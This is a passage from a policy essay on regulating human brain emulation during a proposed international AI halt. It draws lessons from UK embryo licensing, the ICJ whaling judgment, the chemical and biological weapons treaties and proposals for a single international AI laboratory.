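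A voluntary code suits a small field whose scientists depend on universities, funders and journals that can require it, but it cannot stop someone who needs none of them. The ethical basis is also still under discussion. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes a framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed in September 2026. As the paper's title suggests, the framework starts from the features of a model that might matter morally, rather than from whether the model counts as an embryo.

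### The proposal to move the limit

In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes the announcement by the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, who said that research after day 14 would give new insight into early development. In the HFEA's statement, he argued that science had advanced a great deal since 1990 and that researchers were increasingly able to sustain embryos for longer.

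The government has not acted on the recommendation. The HFEA's *Authority minutes* (2026) record that in March the health department's chief scientific adviser accepted the need for reform and agreed to consider how to take it forward. By July, the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026) mentioned two bills of interest in the government's new programme, one on the health service and patient records and the other on regulation in general.

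On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended going slightly further, to 30 days. The extra time would let researchers study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone working beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The proposal therefore combines a fixed maximum with the case-by-case limits of the voluntary code.

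Norah Fogarty, first author of the Crick's 2017 paper and now at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the limit is an ethical question for society, not a scientific one. She supports the change, partly because the Council consulted the public, including a citizens' summit of 110 people. Smajdor replies that the public learned about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

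A research limit is easiest to agree on before anyone can reach it, and pressure to move it grows once someone can. Supporters of a halt on human emulation should expect the same. If a law banned it today, hardly anyone would lose by it, but laboratories would ask to loosen the ban as soon as mouse emulations worked. In Britain, at least, Parliament would have to approve any change to the embryo research limit, which is still 14 days as of December 2026.

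### What would carry over to emulation

The licensing system would transfer well to brain emulation. Unlike a laboratory seeking an exemption under the draft treaty, a British scientist knows the tests in advance and, if the HFEA refuses a licence, can ask for reconsideration and then go to court. The necessity test would be particularly useful. A regulator could ask an emulation laboratory whether a smaller brain, a single region or a model with fixed synapses would answer its research question, and license the larger model only if none of these would.

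A list of permitted purposes would be less useful, because an entry such as "increasing knowledge about how brains learn" would sound as reasonable as the one on embryo development but would permit a search for better AI training methods. The list would have to exclude work whose main product is a learning rule for other networks.

Britain also separates the power to license research from the power to change the 14-day limit. The HFEA can approve genome editing research in under five months, but it can't allow research beyond 14 days, even if it strongly favours doing so. This separation matters because a regulator that works closely with a field for decades may come to share its researchers' hopes. Similarly, an emulation regulator could decide individual applications and tighten the rules in an emergency, while only the governments behind the halt could loosen them.

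The draft treaty does not mention emulation, and the cloning case shows why that is risky. A court that interpreted a halt by its purpose, as Lord Bingham interpreted the 1990 Act, might well conclude that a human emulation was the kind of machine intelligence the halt was meant to prevent. A narrower reading could leave emulation unregulated. Parliament closed part of such a gap in 19 days, but the United States and China might take years to agree on an amendment to the draft treaty.

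The 14-day limit has no counterpart in emulation. Every embryo starts as a single cell and passes through the same stages, visible under a microscope, in roughly the same order, whereas an emulation of an adult brain would be complete as soon as it started. Regulators could limit the time it ran, excluding time in storage as the 1990 Act does, but this would restrict how much the emulation experienced and not what it could do. Developers could also easily get round the limit by running emulations faster or copying them. At five times natural speed, an emulation would experience 70 days in two weeks, and a thousand copies running at natural speed for 14 days would have 38 years of experience between them. Regulators could limit the number of neurons instead, since neurons can be counted, but as with the animal models, the count can't show whether a system is an emulation.

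Embryo records are reliable partly because embryos are scarce. Niakan's team had to obtain each one from a consenting patient through a licensed clinic, and nobody could have duplicated them quickly. However, a laboratory could copy an emulation to another country in the time it takes to transfer a file, and its own records would still list only one emulation.

Emulation licensing can also tolerate less failure than embryo licensing. A laboratory that kept an embryo until day 15 would commit a serious crime and damage public trust, but the harm would stop there, and prosecuting it afterwards would be a reasonable response. If a laboratory used an emulation licence to build a dangerous AI, a ten-year prison sentence might come too late to prevent the harm. Licences like the HFEA's are therefore better suited to protecting emulated people from their makers than to protecting everyone else from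 AI development disguised as emulation.

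## Scientific whaling and the International Court of Justice

A British laboratory needs an independent regulator's approval to experiment on embryos. The international whaling treaty instead lets each government decide whether to issue research permits to its own citizens. Under such permits, Japan killed more than 10,000 minke whales in the Antarctic after a worldwide ban on commercial whaling took effect. Australia sued, calling the research a cover for commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, decided in Australia's favour without ruling on Japan's real motive.

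### The ban and its exemption

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling is meant to both conserve whales and keep whaling sustainable. Its detailed rules are in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority, though an amendment doesn't bind a country that objects in time. In 1982 the Commission set the limits for commercial catches to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the ban by 1990, but the ban is still in force.

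Article VIII exempts whaling under a valid scientific permit from the rest of the treaty. A government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so selling the meat is legal. Almost the same wording appears in a 1937 agreement, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, which was written when there was no general ban on whaling.

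Japan objected to the 1982 ban but withdrew its objection in 1986, which Australia attributed to American pressure. The ban began to bind Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan started its first Antarctic research programme the next season. In 1983 a Japanese official had described the government's goal as ensuring that whaling could continue "in some form or another". Japan told the court that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. It argued that the Commission had justified the ban by a lack of data, so it made sense to start collecting data at once.

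### The second Antarctic programme

The programme that Australia challenged, JARPA II, began in November 2005. Its four aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in whale populations, and improve the rules for managing minke whales. Japan relied on the first two aims to explain why it needed about twice as many minke whales as before, and two additional species.

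| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, 103 in 2012–13, about 450 on average |
| Fin whale | 50, after two trial seasons | 18 over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after two trial seasons | None |

Japan blamed the low minke catches on a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. It spared the humpbacks because the Commission's chair had asked it to. By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's aims.

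### How the court reasoned

The judges first considered who decides whether whaling is scientific. They accepted that a government may refuse a permit or set conditions on it, but they held that whether the killing is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

Australia wanted the court to define scientific research by four criteria: a clear question, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale populations. The judges said these mostly described good research, and declined to write their own definition. They accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, so the case depended on whether Japan was killing the whales for the purposes of that research. They judged this by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

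This test made motive largely irrelevant. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had said the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat. Such remarks could not disqualify the programme, because governments often pursue several goals. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Japan could sell the meat but not kill extra whales to fund the research.

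The judges did not find lethal methods unreasonable in themselves, because some data, such as stomach contents, can only come from dead whales. But they expected a plan for a much larger hunt to consider whether tissue samples from living whales, satellite tags or sightings could replace some of the killing. When a judge asked what analysis of such alternatives Japan had done, Japan cited a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997 and an unpublished 2007 paper on the earlier programme. The 2007 paper favoured lethal methods partly because they could recover the cost of the research.

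The sample sizes did the most damage. One of Japan's research questions was whether the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant was changing. The number of whales needed to answer it depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect and how long they are willing to wait. If 90% are pregnant at the start, Japan's own calculations give these annual catches:

| Rate of decline to detect | Whales per year, over six years | Whales per year, over 12 years |
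|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

Nobody disputed the formula, but a researcher could justify almost any catch from 45 to 1,617 by choosing the inputs. Japan used a six-year period for minke whales and a 12-year period for the other species. It explained few of its choices, and they consistently led to a catch of about 850. The court thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had picked the total first and then chosen inputs to match. Even Japan's own expert witness called the six-year period arbitrary and suspected that funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that influence.

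The planned catches of fin and humpback whales were too small. Under Japan's plan, detecting a particular change in the age of sexual maturity required at least 131 whales of each species a year, but Japan set the catch at 50 of each. The factory ship also couldn't haul the larger fin whales aboard, which ruled out a random sample. These flaws also weakened the case for the minke catch, because Japan had justified that catch by the need to study competition among all three species.

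Japan never changed its aims or targets, even after years of catching far fewer whales than planned. It told the court that smaller catches could still give useful results if the research ran longer or researchers accepted less accuracy. This argument made the low catches easier to defend, but it also made the target of 850 harder to justify. The judges also noted that JARPA II had no end date and involved little cooperation with other research institutions.

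On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Any whaling outside the research exemption, other than aboriginal subsistence hunting, fell under the ban, so the court did not need to find that JARPA II was commercial. It ordered Japan to revoke the programme's permits and issue no more for it.

### The dissent

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) argued that the court should have presumed Japan's good faith and left the science to the Commission's Scientific Committee. On this view, Australia had to prove that the programme was unreasonable. Owada traced the reasonableness test to a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones, in which judges asked only whether a government had coherent reasoning and respectable scientific support. Owada thought JARPA II would pass that test even if most whale scientists disagreed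 with it. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) objected that the treaty contains no reasonableness test.

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also treats the shift in the burden of proof as decisive. The dissenters have a point about the text, since Article VIII lets a government set the number of whales as it thinks fit, and JARPA II failed because of its numbers. Owada also notes that the treaty's drafters considered requiring governments to consult the Commission before issuing permits, but did not adopt the idea.

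But Owada would have required "conclusive and indisputable evidence" of bad faith, which another country could hardly ever obtain. Japan knew how it had arrived at 850, while Australia could only infer it from the published plan. An emulation laboratory would likewise know more about its own reasons than an inspector would, so it makes sense for the laboratory to explain why it needs an exemption.

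### What Japan did next

The judgment left the permit system in place. The court refused Australia's request for a general order against unscientific permits because the treaty already forbade them. It said it expected Japan to consider the judgment before issuing any new permits. Japan redesigned its research and continued whaling under scientific permits until 2019, when it left the Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling.

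People's Daily Online's *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (2026), an opinion piece from Chinese state media, calls the present hunt illegal. Its Chinese version says Japan killed more than 20,000 whales in the name of research between 1986 and 2019 and produced just over 100 papers. It presents the withdrawal as Japan's answer to the judgment, but the two were five years apart, so other causes may have mattered more. Japan defends its whaling by saying it now hunts only in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The industry no longer needs a scientific purpose. In August 2026, a whaling ship with storage for 450 tons of meat visited the port of Hakata to encourage people to eat more whale, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

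### The court's questions, put to an emulation project

Most of what the court examined has a close equivalent in emulation research.

| Evidence about JARPA II | Question for an emulation laboratory |
|---|---|
| Sample sizes | Does the amount of training match the stated biological aim? |
| Little study of non-lethal methods | Did the laboratory consider a smaller brain region, fixed synapses or less training? |
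| Unchanged targets | When the plan changed, did the laboratory revise its request for computing? |
| Few papers | Has it compared its model with recordings from a real brain? |
| No end date | When will the project finish, and what should it have shown by then? |
| Little cooperation | Do neuroscientists elsewhere work with the laboratory or use its results? |
| Sale of meat | Would it train the model as much if it couldn't sell the result? |

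Suppose a laboratory wants to set the free parameters of a model of the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which has about 120,000 neurons. Scaling down Schons's figure for a human brain gives about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per simulated second. If the laboratory fits the model to a 42-minute recording, makes 1,000 passes and triples the computation for backpropagation, it needs

1.4 × 10¹³ × 2,520 × 1,000 × 3 ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP

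Training 50 versions, as was done for flyvis, would take about 5 × 10²¹. If the laboratory asked for 10²⁴, nearly 200 times as much, a regulator could reasonably suspect that it was training something else. The laboratory could defend the larger figure by assuming more passes or more versions, much as Japan could choose its research periods. A regulator should therefore ask for the reasons behind each assumption before training starts, and compare the plan with what the laboratory does.

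The test has two weaknesses when applied to emulation. The court took Japan's aims as given, so a vague aim could justify almost any training run, just as a vague entry on a list of permitted purposes could. The test also mainly detects excess. This suited whaling, because each whale killed unnecessarily was a separate harm and the size of the hunt was a good measure of the damage. The test would catch a large AI training run labelled as emulation but, like a limit on computing, would probably miss a powerful learning rule discovered in a small project on fly brains.

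### When a state licenses its own exemptions

Japan's government gave the permits to an institute that it supervised and had long subsidised. Before issuing the first permit, it had to send its plan to the Scientific Committee, which could comment on the plan but not reject it. In 2005, 63 of the committee's participants declined to take part in the review because they had not finished assessing the previous programme, but Japan went ahead anyway. The court found by 13 votes to three that Japan had followed the review procedure. Japan had therefore obeyed the rules for obtaining an exemption, even though it broke the ban every year it issued permits. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* disagrees with the finding on procedure, arguing that Japan had complied in form but not in substance.

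The Commission's guidelines had become stricter by the time of the judgment. They called for applicants to explain why non-lethal methods or existing data would not be enough, and provided for reviews during and after a programme. But the committee's conclusions were still only advice.

The court was the only outside body that could overrule Japan, and it was slow. Australia filed its case in May 2010, more than four years after JARPA II began, and waited almost four more for a ruling. Australia could sue only because both countries had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, which the United States and China do not accept. A large AI training run can finish in months, so a similar lawsuit would end long after someone had built and copied the model.

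The draft treaty avoids part of this problem because no government could grant itself an exemption for training. Controlled research is more vulnerable to it, since the laboratory's own government would monitor the work. The whaling evidence suggests that the international division reviewing such research needs the power to stop a project immediately, and that permits should expire unless the division renews them.

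Even a strong international licensor can't stop a country from leaving. Japan's departure mainly affected whales in its own waters, but a single government that left an AI halt could defeat the halt's purpose for everyone. Governments might be more likely to stay if the halt allowed some emulation research under joint control than if it refused all of it, although nobody knows whether a similar compromise would have kept Japan in the Commission.

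## One international laboratory, and the chemical weapons precedent

Under joint control, a single laboratory run by many countries could be the only place in the world where anyone may emulate a human brain. Inspectors would have one site to watch, and nobody elsewhere could defend a suspicious AI project by calling it human brain emulation. The closest legal precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets each member country make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, mostly in one inspected facility.

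### One small facility per country

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which publishes the official text, carries out the inspections. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists the chemicals of greatest concern, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they pose a high risk to the treaty's purpose and have few commercial uses.

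A country may make or hold these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. It can never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also limits where production can take place.

| Place | Purposes | Limit | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The national total of one tonne | Yes |
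| One other facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The single facility has to be small as well as open to inspectors. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines can't be set up to run continuously. These limits would make it hard for a country that turned against the treaty to make an arsenal there quickly.

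At least 180 days before a new facility opens, the country must send the OPCW the facility's location, a technical description and an equipment inventory. Every year the country forecasts the facility's production, and afterwards it reports what the facility made, used and stored. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments. At the smaller inspected facilities, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

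The lowest tier is generous, since 100 grams of VX could in theory kill thousands of people. That makes sense in a treaty aimed mainly at armies, which would need many tonnes. The original rules were still too strict in places. Countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending each other any Schedule 1 chemical, including the tiny samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. An exception for samples of up to five milligrams took effect in 1999.

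These facilities are national, so the precedent supports one inspected emulation laboratory in each country more directly than one for the whole world.

### A weapon defined by purpose, type and quantity

Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention couldn't ban them outright. Article II counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A water company can store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with the same chlorine has made chemical weapons. The quantity test matters because a government can lie about its intentions more easily than it can explain a large stockpile of nerve agent.

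The definition applies to every toxic chemical, whatever its origin. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichok agents weren't on Schedule 1 then, but they already counted as weapons when used to kill. The treaty's members added them to the schedule, effective June 2020, and OPCW (2020) explained that the existing declaration rules now applied to them, including those for the single facility. So a new chemical could escape routine declarations for a while, but it would still be banned as a weapon.

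A halt on AI could use the same structure, with a broad ban based on purpose, type and quantity, and a list of activities that laboratories must declare. For instance, a laboratory that said it was running one human emulation could justify tens of thousands of AI chips but not half a million. The list would need regular updates, but a type of brain model wouldn't fall outside the law just because the drafters hadn't heard of it.

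Inspecting declared sites doesn't prevent secret ones. Five months after the OPCW announced that Russia's declared stockpile had been destroyed, the Skripals were poisoned. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by type, quantity and purpose. It allows peaceful and protective work with dangerous microbes, but sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

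The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government presented as civilian biotechnology. Some of its staff did develop vaccines and medicines, while others adapted plague, anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

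An emulation institute could hide AI development behind real neuroscience in the same way. Inspections would help, but they might not be enough. American and British teams visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, and their hosts still denied making weapons. Equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, much as the same chips can run a brain model or train an AI.

Quantity limits also work less well for biological agents than for chemicals such as sarin, because a few bacteria can multiply into tonnes. Human emulation resembles both. Inspectors can count the thousands of chips needed to run an emulation, but anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

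### Proposals for a single AI laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban training runs above a certain size everywhere else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the draft treaty's ceiling. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for new ideas.

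The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and have no internet connection. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate groups, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and describes MAGIC as a way to bring dangerous AI under democratic oversight.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest "cognitive emulation" as one kind of AI for MAGIC. It imitates human-like processes so that its abilities have predictable limits. Despite the name, it doesn't copy a brain, so a halt would have to treat it as de novo AI.

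Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial model based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the Manhattan Project are not good guides because AI as capable as humans would have mainly commercial uses. Forethought's later plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes a project that would hire existing companies to build the AI. It would have nine founding countries, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

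Both proposals aim to build more advanced AI, which a halt is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues reject a joint AI project for now because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, though they list a cautious, globally monitored project among possible conditions for ending the halt. A joint emulation laboratory would have to operate during the halt, so its supporters need to show that emulation is safer than the work MAGIC would do.

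CERN remains a popular model for joint science. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) cites it in calling on scientists to respond together to AI's growing role in research. Since 1954, European governments have shared expensive machines at CERN that few of them could have built alone. Each member has one vote on the governing council, although richer countries pay more.

CERN is good evidence that countries can govern a large laboratory together, but weaker evidence that they could govern an emulation laboratory. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available, whereas an emulation laboratory would need to keep secrets. CERN also has no legal monopoly, so other countries may build a rival collider.

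### What one laboratory could contain

Large-scale scanning of human brains would be fairly easy to concentrate in one laboratory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo with rough estimates made partly with the AI model Claude, estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare the tissue. This assumes a method that swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under light microscopes. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so a secret project would have trouble buying enough. But a slower project could use 1,600 microscopes over ten years, so the law should limit the volume of tissue scanned as well as the speed.

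Small samples could be exempt, as small quantities are under the chemical treaty's lowest tier. That tier lets an ordinary laboratory make just under 100 grams of controlled chemicals a year, or one ten-thousandth of the national one-tonne limit. The same fraction of a human brain is about 120 cubic millimetres, more than 100 times the largest piece of human cortex mapped so far, so present research could continue without a licence. Regulators would still have to count related projects together, because otherwise 10,000 laboratories could map a whole brain between them.

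The international laboratory could keep the detailed human data from the large scans in-house, but it could not contain coarser data, because hospitals everywhere have MRI scans and researchers have already published the mapped piece of human cortex.

Running human emulations is the easiest part of the work to concentrate in one laboratory. By the memo's estimates, each emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, at least 600 times what the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. But the world would have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough for some 2,000 emulations. The laboratory's monopoly would therefore depend on monitoring every other large data centre.

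Animal connectomes and analysis code can no longer be confined to one laboratory, since even hobbyists have them. Future animal work would also be hard to confine. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of emulating a brain of under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many governments and some companies could afford.

Experiments on how neurons learn could be cheaper still. The memo estimates that a million measurements on neurons grown in dishes would cost about $100 million and need 60 microscopes. Much of this work would resemble ordinary medical research, so forcing it into one building would do a lot of damage. A single laboratory would therefore control who could run a human emulation, but not the discoveries most useful to AI developers.

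### Inspection and theft

Allowing human emulation in only one laboratory would mainly simplify the rule, because inspectors who found it anywhere else wouldn't have to decide whether the work was legitimate. The same inspectors could stay at the laboratory for years and learn what normal work looks like. Scher and colleagues suggest permanent American and Chinese auditors for projects that are hard to tell from restricted research. Several laboratories could each have permanent auditors too, but the field is so small that finding enough qualified ones might be difficult.

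Putting all the research in one laboratory also gives thieves a better target. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers an AI project under the US government, warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present situation does.

An emulation would be much harder to steal than an AI model because the file is so large. The memo puts the information needed to run one at 3 to 5 petabytes, while an AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second, the emulation would take 28 to 46 days to copy and the AI model 27 minutes. Keeping the laboratory off the internet would make it safer, though an insider could carry out the emulation on 100 to 170 large hard disks. File size would not protect a new learning rule, which could fit on a page and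 might be all a thief wants.

Forethought suggests encrypting an AI's parameters and giving each founding member a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This could protect a stored emulation, but the laboratory would have to unlock the emulation to run it. It would also let four of the nine founders keep an emulated person switched off. The plan's kill switches, which the leaders of every founding country could use, raise the same problem. An emulation's kill switch should at least save the person's current state before stopping the program.

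### Independent results and excluded countries

A single laboratory might commit to the wrong approach, with nobody outside able to show the mistake. The Human Brain Project is a warning from brain simulation. The European Union launched it in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over ten years, partly to pursue goals that the earlier Blue Brain Project had set for simulating a rodent brain. State of Brain Emulation 2025 reports that several of those goals were harder to reach than expected. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists protested that the project was too narrow and badly run, and its leadership changed the following year. The neuroscientists could judge the project partly because they had their own laboratories.

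CERN deals with this problem by having two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, record separate collisions of the same kind with different detectors. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012. An emulation laboratory could also have two teams, but if both built their models from the same scan, any errors in it would end up in both models. Scanning destroys the brain, so the teams couldn't scan it again to check. An independent test would need a scan of a second person's brain, at about $4 billion by the memo's estimate, which is reasonable for a project that already costs tens of billions.

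Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralisation could slow research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. A halt could instead follow the chemical treaty more closely and allow one laboratory per country. That would make independent checks easier, but each government would have sole control over its emulated people and would be tempted to copy and edit the most useful ones. National laboratories are therefore more reasonable for scanning than for running emulations.

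Countries without a role in the laboratory might fear what it was making. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that states could see another country's national AI project as a threat to their security and prosperity. An international project reduces this fear only if the countries most likely to feel threatened belong to it. Forethought's plan leaves China out of the founding group because the United States probably wouldn't agree to include it, though China could join later. That arrangement would not suit a halt that depends on China's cooperation.

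Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban and share the benefits, while restricting who could do the most sensitive research. Forethought would give countries outside the project a share of its equity and cheap access to its AI, provided they stopped training frontier models themselves. Emulation would bring these countries less, mostly medical and scientific benefits, because an emulated worker costing $40,000 an hour would not earn a profit. But the lack of profit would also give them less reason to start a rival laboratory.

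### Power in one institution

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Creating one would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation. An emulation laboratory would have less economic power, but it would decide whose brain to copy, who could edit the copy and whether to keep the copy running.

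Scher and colleagues acknowledge the charge that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. Their comparison supports a halt, but it doesn't show that one emulation laboratory is better than several.

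Separating the laboratory from its regulator would help more. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a joint research laboratory alongside a political council, a scientific commission and an agency that monitors compliance. If the agency that enforced the halt also ran the emulation laboratory, it would approve its own work, as Japan did with its whaling permits. The chemical treaty avoids this because countries run the facilities and the OPCW inspects them.

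A limit on equipment, like the one on reaction vessels, could also restrict what the laboratory's managers could do. With 20,000 H100-equivalents, they could run roughly one emulation at natural speed, far too few to breed a workforce by copying and selection. However, the same chips could train an AI past the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in about 35 hours at 40% efficiency, faster than a 500-litre chemical plant can produce an arsenal. Occasional inspections would therefore be far too infrequent, and the laboratory's regulator would have to monitor the chips continuously.

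## Discoveries about learning, and limits on publishing them

Continuous monitoring can show what an emulation laboratory's chips are doing, but it can't stop researchers from publishing what they learn. Permitted work on plasticity in mice, for example, might reveal a learning rule that would also let AI developers train their models with far less data or computing. Whether a halt should restrict such publications depends first on how likely such discoveries are.

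### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Some people who would welcome a human emulation still oppose research towards one, because they think solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous. Researchers have to reproduce many separate things, such as how neurons fire and how synapses change over minutes and over days, and some are much harder than others. For years, then, they may be able to copy part of what makes brains intelligent without being able to copy a person. On this view, an AI developer needs only the useful parts, but an emulation is safe only if it has nearly all the parts, including whatever makes people care about one another.

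Emulation researchers could try to avoid that stage. If they left out plasticity, the model might behave like its original for a minute or so, but it couldn't learn, and it would be about as useful as a language model. If they filled the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, the fitted parts might not work as a human brain does, which would weaken the case for trusting the result. They could also keep everything secret until they finished, but a project that employs thousands of people for decades would probably leak. Some AI developers would welcome the leaks. Flourish, for example, has reportedly raised $500 million and is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

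In *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, Rao (2024) records a similar worry among about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders who met in Berkeley. In their table of risks, they note that even a partial emulation might influence the development of general AI, and that work on brain-like AI could bring unsafe AI sooner.

Others have tried to put a number on the danger, and their number is tiny. Suppose neuroscience accounts for a share F of AI progress, the world spends S dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and emulation research receives an extra I dollars. If every dollar contributes equally, AI arrives sooner by

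F × I ÷ S years

With F at 3%, I at $100 million and S at $1.5 billion, that is 0.002 years, or most of a day.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% is a judgement based partly on the history of deep learning. Of 20 major advances since 1958, the estimate attributes two directly to neuroscience, the artificial neural network and the convolutional network, whose design goes back to studies of the cat's visual cortex. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the remaining 13, including backpropagation and the transformer, have none. In some cases, ideas went from computer science to neuroscience. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, in which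 a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine cells behave much as the algorithm would predict.

This record is good evidence that an extra $100 million would make little difference today. But counting all 20 advances equally undervalues the first, since most of the others are improvements to neural networks. The average also doesn't show the chance of one large discovery, which the high column allows for by assuming a 20% chance per decade of a finding that brings AI forward by five years. On those figures, an average of four days equals one chance in 500 of a five-year jump, which a government that had agreed to a halt might well want to prevent.

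A halt would make most AI research illegal, leaving neuroscience as one of the few lawful sources of new ideas about learning. Its share of any remaining progress would therefore probably be far above the assumed 3%. A human emulation would also cost tens of billions of dollars rather than $100 million. For $20 billion, the same formula gives about five months on the central assumptions and two years on the high ones.

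The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the estimate is about the average dollar spent in a field that is nowhere near a human emulation, while the warning is about a project that has begun to succeed. Past neuroscience can't refute the warning, because nobody has had a powerful partial emulation to exploit, but it doesn't support the warning either. AI developers have so far gained little from maps of fly brain wiring and recordings of neural activity. A halt could reasonably leave most emulation research open, including connectomics, which even some who accept the warning think may be harmless. Research on plasticity deserves more caution, because a single result could matter a great deal.

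### The bird flu papers

Virologists have already had to decide whether to publish a result that might be dangerous. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two groups showed that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam mutated the virus and passed it repeatedly through ferrets until it infected animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic virus. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died.

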